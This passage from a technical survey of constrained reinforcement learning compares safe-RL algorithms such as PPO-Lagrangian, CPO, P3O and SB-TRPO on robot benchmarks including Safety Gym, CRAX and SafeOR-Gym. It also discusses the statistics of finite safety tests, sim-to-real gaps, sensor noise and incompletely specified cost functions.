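Gradients can also be unreliable for more ordinary reasons. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient even while the reward was improving, possibly because they used too few samples. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro et al., 2023) found that a single update from the same policy can lead to a wide range of returns. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) measured this spread for PPO by updating one policy with many different batches of data. On a simulated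 walker, the returns had a standard deviation of 799 and a correlation of only 0.20 with the critic's values. Penalising states where the critic predicted extreme outcomes cut the standard deviation to 196. On another robot, whose critic was more accurate, the same penalty raised the standard deviation from 265 to 413.

However, *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found almost spherical peaks when it plotted the objective around trained policies for the hopper, the humanoid and other robots. This need not contradict the fractal plots, which show untrained policies. The smooth region around Wang and colleagues' trained hopper fits both results. But *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), which studies policies trained to imitate an expert, found good and bad policies very close together, although the training loss was smooth there.

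On standard benchmarks nobody knows the optimal value function, so a poor result could come from a rough objective, an inaccurate critic or a bad optimiser. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) addresses this by starting from a value function with a known kink and constructing a control task for which that function is optimal. Researchers can then measure a learned policy's error at the kink.

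## What benchmarks and real machines show

Trained policies could be safe despite rough gradients and gaps in the convergence theorems. Researchers have tested this mostly on simulated robots, where constrained policy gradients often bring the average cost close to its limit. But on the harder tasks, no method has both performed well and avoided violations in nearly every episode. Controllers that stay within limits in simulation can also exceed them on real robots.

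### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it enters a marked hazard, hits a fragile vase or makes other unsafe contact. The robot is a point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged machine called Doggo. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards give 18 constrained problems. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the policy can't memorise a safe route.

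Ray and colleagues at OpenAI trained five algorithms on all 18 problems with three random seeds each. They scaled the results so that PPO, which ignores the cost, scores 1 in every column.

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
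| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but left more than half of the excess cost, which surprised the researchers because CPO is the method that bounds cost at every update.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots, camera input and tasks with speed limits, and added a library of 16 algorithms. Its experiments use a cost limit of 25 per episode, as do CRAX and the SteinGate tests. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98 per cent lower cost than PPO and 45 per cent lower reward. Navigation among random obstacles was harder. PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost within the limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks, and CPO did so on only 8.

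These scores also depend on the implementation. On one navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in Ji and colleagues' library, at 1.5 times the limit, but stayed within it in OpenAI's, at 0.77 times.

### CRAX: more tasks and more seeds

CRAX simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, which makes larger comparisons practical. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They used ten seeds, and each run lasted 500 million steps. Besides navigation, the tasks include walking under a low ceiling and walking with certain feet off the ground.

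A method wins a task if it earns the highest reward among the methods with an average cost below 25. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and level. Its last column gives each method's highest average cost across those combinations.

| Method | Wins | Tasks within the limit | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 36.3 |
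| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 25.3 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 1 | 79% | 26.5 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 418 |
| PPO with the Sauté budget | 1 | 25% | 480.5 |
| PPO, no safety method | 2 | 12% | 1,245 |

PPO-Lagrangian met every limit on the two harder levels, but its reward was often low. On the hardest version of the goal-reaching task, its reward was 7, while P3O reached 56 and also stayed within the limit. P3O ranked first most often but exceeded the limit on seven tasks.

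The share of tasks within the limit does not show how far the other tasks exceeded it. P3O's average cost in its seven breaches ranged from 25.2 to 29.0. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, an average over 128 episodes has a standard error of 1.8, so chance could explain some of these breaches, but not the Sauté version's average of 480.5.

PPO-Lagrangian's low rewards may also be due more to tuning than to Lagrange multipliers. On a box-pushing task, narrowing PPO's clipping range from 1 ± 0.3, the setting used in the main comparison, to 1 ± 0.1 raised the reward from 25 to 81, while the cost stayed just under 25. FOCOPS earned a reward of about 50 on the same task.

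A low cost can also mean that the robot does almost nothing. In the hardest version of the walking task with raised feet, five of the safe methods had average costs below 2 and rewards of at most 0.1. PPO, which ignores the cost limit, still met it on three tasks, so the other methods' success on those tasks is weak evidence that their safety mechanisms work.

Final scores don't show what happens during training, which Tomilin and colleagues measured for four methods on the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average but also violated the limit most on seven of the eight tasks. On a humanoid task with a speed limit, its cost averaged more than twice the limit over the whole run, although the final policy was within the limit. PID control of the multiplier reduced violations on every task where either Lagrangian version had any, which supports Stooke and colleagues' case for it.

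When the policy received 64 × 64 pixel camera images instead of positions and distances, none of the methods learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, nor did PPO without constraints. On the other three, rewards fell and the methods broke the cost limit more often.

The researchers also ran 20 seeds to find out how many are needed for a reliable comparison. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score was about 90 per cent of the mean on either side. It narrowed to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five, then improved only slowly. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. The Safety Gym results above use only three seeds per problem, although averaging over 18 problems makes them more reliable.

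### Tasks with a known best answer

In robot benchmarks, the most reward a safe policy could earn is unknown, so a low score might mean a weak algorithm or an impossible task. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) used industrial planning problems, such as running power generators or scheduling maintenance, for which a conventional optimiser can compute the best reward under all the constraints. They counted a problem as solved if an algorithm's reward was within 35 per cent of the optimum and its cost was below 25.

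At least one of eight algorithms solved each of five case studies, but none solved the other three, which involved blending raw materials and scheduling a chemical plant. TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall, but it met the cost limit in only five of the eight cases and solved only three. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to abrupt changes in what is feasible. A small change in an action can start a different sequence of jobs and break a constraint many steps later, so the gradient gives little information about how to improve the policy.

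Costs measured during training were also poor predictors of costs in a separate evaluation. On the maintenance problem, the two figures differed by more than 100, or four times the limit, for both P3O and FOCOPS.

### Requiring zero cost

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit makes no sense when every violation is a catastrophe, and set the limit to zero. Their algorithm modifies the trust-region update:

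maximise J(new)
subject to J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) − β (J_C(old) − c*) and average KL ≤ δ.

Here c* is the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can reach. The update must therefore achieve a fraction β of the greatest possible cost reduction, and can use the remaining freedom to raise the reward. With β = 1, it makes the full reduction, as CPO does when it recovers from a violation. The main tests used β = 0.75.

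In practice, SB-TRPO computes one step that raises the reward as fast as possible and another that lowers the cost as fast as possible, then mixes them. Suppose the cost step would lower the cost by 2 and the reward step would raise the cost by 1. The required reduction is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Giving the cost step a weight of 5/6 and the reward step the remaining 1/6 achieves exactly this reduction, since 5/6 × 2 − 1/6 × 1 = 1.5.

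Wagner and colleagues prove that a short enough mixed step lowers the cost without lowering the reward, provided the cost step doesn't itself lower the reward. They also prove that the exact update converges to the lowest possible cost and, for β below 1, to the highest reward at that cost. The convergence proof covers only finite problems, and both results assume exact values for quantities that have to be estimated in training.

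The algorithm was tested on the harder versions of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million steps and five seeds. All the other methods had a cost limit of zero. These are the results for Point Goal, in which the point robot drives to a series of goals.

| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |
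| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 |

The robot earns reward by approaching a goal and loses it by moving away, so CPO's negative return means it did worse than standing still. SB-TRPO made useful progress, but about one in three of its episodes contained a violation. On an easier task, driving a car in a circle, SB-TRPO was safe in 99 per cent of episodes. On each of the four goal-reaching and pushing tasks, the method with the highest share of safe episodes reached between 84 and 93 per cent, but its return was negative.

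A positive limit can narrow SB-TRPO's advantage. With the limit raised to 15, an early Lagrangian method called RCPO was safe in 71 per cent of Point Goal episodes. Counting episodes with a violation as zero, its average return was 1.0 and SB-TRPO's was 1.6, with results varying by about 0.5 between seeds. Wagner and colleagues argue that the right limit differs for every task. At a limit of 15, CPO's share of safe episodes on a swimming task fell from 99 per cent to almost zero. SB-TRPO used the same β throughout.

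They blame the remaining violations partly on the cost signal. A navigation robot incurs cost only when it touches something, so it learns nothing from near misses. They recommend adding a safeguard when the policy is deployed.

### How CPO becomes safe but useless

Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which CPO fails. In a delivery-drone version of it, the drone first decides whether to leave its hangar. If it leaves, it takes either a clear route, which earns a reward, or a blocked route, which ends in a crash. Under the best policy, the drone always leaves and takes the clear route.

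Suppose the untrained policy leaves the hangar with probability 0.5 and, once outside, takes the blocked route with probability 0.5, so it crashes in a quarter of episodes. The crash limit is zero and no policy in the trust region reaches it, so CPO ignores the reward and lowers the crash probability as fast as it can. Staying in the hangar helps as much as choosing the clear route, so CPO makes both more likely. One update might lower the probability of leaving to 0.45 and the probability of taking the blocked route to 0.40, which would reduce the crash probability to 0.18.

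CPO never again raises the probability of leaving, because leaving more often means crashing more often as long as the drone might still take the blocked route. The trust region also prevents any probability from reaching zero, since the KL divergence would then be infinite. The crash probability stays above zero, so CPO ignores the reward forever. The drone can never deliver in more than half of the episodes, however long it trains.

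With β = 0.75 and the same trust region, the crash probability only has to fall to about 0.197. SB-TRPO can then raise the probability of leaving to about 0.52 and lower the probability of the blocked route to 0.38, so the drone crashes less often and delivers more.

The experiments fit this explanation. Most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the direction of increasing reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that CPO spent much of its time in recovery. In videos of a task where a car had to reach goals, the car trained with CPO stayed away from the area that contained the goals and hazards.

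### What a finite test can prove

Suppose a fixed policy fails in each episode with probability p, independently of the other episodes. The probability of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate when none of the n test episodes fails, which is roughly 3/n.

| Clean episodes | Failure rate could still be |
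|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

CRAX evaluates each policy over 128 episodes, so even a policy that never failed in the test could have a true failure rate as high as one in 43 episodes. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which a policy for a legged robot broke none of its hard constraints in 5,000 episodes. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700. The policy did break its softer limits, most often the limit on body speed, which it exceeded 11.6 per cent of the time.

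In simulation, three million episodes of 1,000 steps take 50 minutes at CRAX's peak speed of about a million steps per second. A real robot that takes 50 steps per second would need almost two years without a break. A single failure during the test would raise the number of episodes required to 4.7 million.

An average cost can be just as hard to check. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1,000 in 3 per cent of its episodes and nothing in the rest. Its expected cost is 30, above the limit of 25. But about 46 per cent of 128-episode tests will contain at most three bad episodes, giving a measured average of 23.4 or less, and the policy will pass.

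Choosing a policy by its test result weakens the evidence further. A policy with a failure rate of 2.3 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing 128 episodes without a failure. If an engineer trains 20 such policies and keeps any that pass, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The engineer therefore has to test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the test. The lunar study used simple terrain because it tested constraint satisfaction rather than robustness to terrain. More episodes on the same terrain would lower the bound for that terrain but would not provide evidence about loose slopes.

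### From simulation to hardware

In the experiment described earlier, Chow and colleagues tested navigation by having a robot drive 500 metres in an office. Recent hardware work concentrates on legged robots, where the constraints usually protect joints and motors.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports violation counts with and without a safety filter. The filter corrects the trained policy's commands with a quadratic program, like the barrier-function filters described earlier. Its two versions measure the distance from the original command differently.

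| Controller | Violations per second in simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3.14 (torque limits) | 10.04 |
| Filter, first version | 0 | 0.80 |
| Filter, second version | 0 | 1.32 |

The filter removed 87 to 92 per cent of the violations on the real robot. But a controller with no violations in simulation had roughly one per second on hardware, all of them in joint speeds. According to the paper, model errors made the real accelerations differ from the predicted ones.

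Constraints during training can make a policy easier to transfer to a real robot. In *LoComposition* (2026), a four-legged robot trained without operating limits appeared to cope with rough terrain, but it was exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator. Adding the limits as constraints cut violations by over 99 per cent. The policy then ran on a physical Unitree Go2 robot without further training and handled obstacles at least 30 per cent as high as its body. Simulators are often least accurate under extreme forces and speeds, so a policy that avoids these has fewer errors to exploit.

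*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) shows that averages can hide violations at single joints. One constrained method, CaT, repeatedly and briefly exceeded the speed limit of upper-body joints, while the paper's method, DeCap, stayed within the limit for the whole recorded run. Tightening DeCap's constraint reduced violations further but raised the error in walking speed from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second. The tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid covered three runs, far too few to estimate the rate of a rare failure.

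The form of the constraint matters too. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trained a policy in simulation and transferred it directly to Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet. Its constraints limit the probability that a randomly chosen time step contains a violation, with early steps weighted more heavily. A limit of 1 per cent may be acceptable for motor torque, but for falling it could allow a fall in every long run, since a fall may take up only a few steps.

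All these robots learned in simulation, which is more common than learning on the real machine. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) states that no method yet guarantees nearly zero violations during learning. It cites two earlier robots that learned to walk in the real world in about 20 minutes. One had six legs, which kept it stable enough not to fall, and the other had four and used a separate policy to get up after falls. The paper's own algorithm, ROGER, also trained a real four-legged robot. As the robot approaches a limit, ROGER increases the weight on a penalty and reduces the weight on the main reward.

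### When the model is wrong

Training under an expected-cost limit or a chance constraint tends to produce policies that only just meet it, which leaves little room for differences between the simulator and the real machine. For example, the noisy corridor policy with a gain of 0.14 has 23 unsafe steps in 1,000, just inside the limit of 25. If the real gusts are 50% stronger than the simulated ones, it has 41.

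A filter also leaves little margin for error in the model. With gusts of at most 0.1, it lets a drone at the centre of the corridor move up to 0.9. If the motors are 20 per cent stronger than modelled, a command to move 0.9 moves the drone 1.08, which takes it through the wall even without wind.

A safety proof can tolerate more error if the policy makes gentle corrections. With the policy u = −0.5x and gusts of at most 0.1, the drone stays between the walls as long as its motors have between 0.2 and 3.8 times their expected strength. If the motors have exactly their expected strength, the drone can withstand gusts of up to 0.5. The engineer can find such ranges by repeating the proof with larger bounds.

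The usual danger for methods that learn safely on the machine is that the machine changes during learning. If a motor weakens after a drone has measured how it responds, the old measurements make a region look safe when it no longer is.

### When the sensors are noisy

Suppose the drone measures its position x with a random error n that has a standard deviation of 0.3. The policy then applies u = −k(x + n), so the controller adds a random push of −kn at every step. The gusts still have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the exploration noise is off. The draught in this table is a steady push of 0.35 per step that the simulator left out.

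| Gain k | Unsafe steps with draught | With sensor noise | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 640,000 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.83 | 1 in 170 million | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 59 |
| 1 | 1 in 25 billion | 1 in 640 | 1 in 50 |

A higher gain resists the draught better but amplifies the sensor noise. A simulator that includes only one of these problems would favour a policy that copes badly with the other.

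Sensor errors can also make a filter fail if it treats the reading as the true state. If the drone is at x = 0.8 but the sensor reads 0.7, the filter permits an action of 0.2, and a gust of 0.1 then takes the drone to 1.1. The filter needs an extra margin at least as large as the biggest sensor error. A proof can fail in the same way unless the verifier includes the sensor error among the disturbances.

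### When the cost leaves something out

Better models and sensors don't help if the designer forgot a hazard. Safety Gym's easier goal-reaching tasks include one vase, but hitting it doesn't count as a violation, so a policy could hit the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. In CRAX's pushing tasks, only the robot's own contacts count, so it can push the block through a hazard without a violation.

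Every method in the preceding sections depends on this choice. A chance constraint would count episodes in which the robot broke the vase as safe, and a filter would let the robot drive into it. A proof would correctly show that the robot never enters a listed hazard. A log barrier or a safe gradient flow would keep the measured cost within its limit throughout training without protecting the vase.

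Ray and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want out of the reward and into the cost. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can also learn costs, and that separating the two helps because prohibitions carry over between tasks. For example, a robot should not strike a person, whether it is assembling furniture or carrying parcels. This is a good reason to write costs separately, but they offer no way to detect a missing cost.

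### What robust training recovers

Robust training exposes the policy to many versions of the machine. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built for this purpose, which can add repeatable disturbances to a simulated robot's commands, sensor readings and mass properties. In the corridor, a gain of 0.5 is unsafe with draughts of up to 0.35, so training with those draughts would push the gain towards 1. At a gain of 1, about one step in 3.5 million is unsafe in a draught of 0.5, which is stronger than any in training. In a draught of 0.8, one step in 44 is unsafe.

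A policy can meet a safety limit on average across simulated machines but always fail on some of them. Suppose 5 per cent of the simulated drones have a fault that causes 500 unsafe steps per episode, and the others have none. The average is 25 unsafe steps per episode, so the policy meets the limit. But an engineer whose drone has the fault gets 500 unsafe steps every episode. To protect that engineer, the algorithm has to enforce the limit on the worst machine in the range, which usually lowers the reward on all the others.

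Robust training also can't make up for information that the policy lacks. With both the draught and the sensor noise, no fixed gain does better than about one unsafe step in 59. A policy with memory could do much better, because it could average many readings to estimate the draught and steer against it.

Engineers can also make some adjustments after training, once they have the real machine. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) allows this by putting the constraints in a low-level controller that follows the learned policy's commands. In tests with a six-legged robot, adjusting the constraints after training sped up the transfer from simulation.
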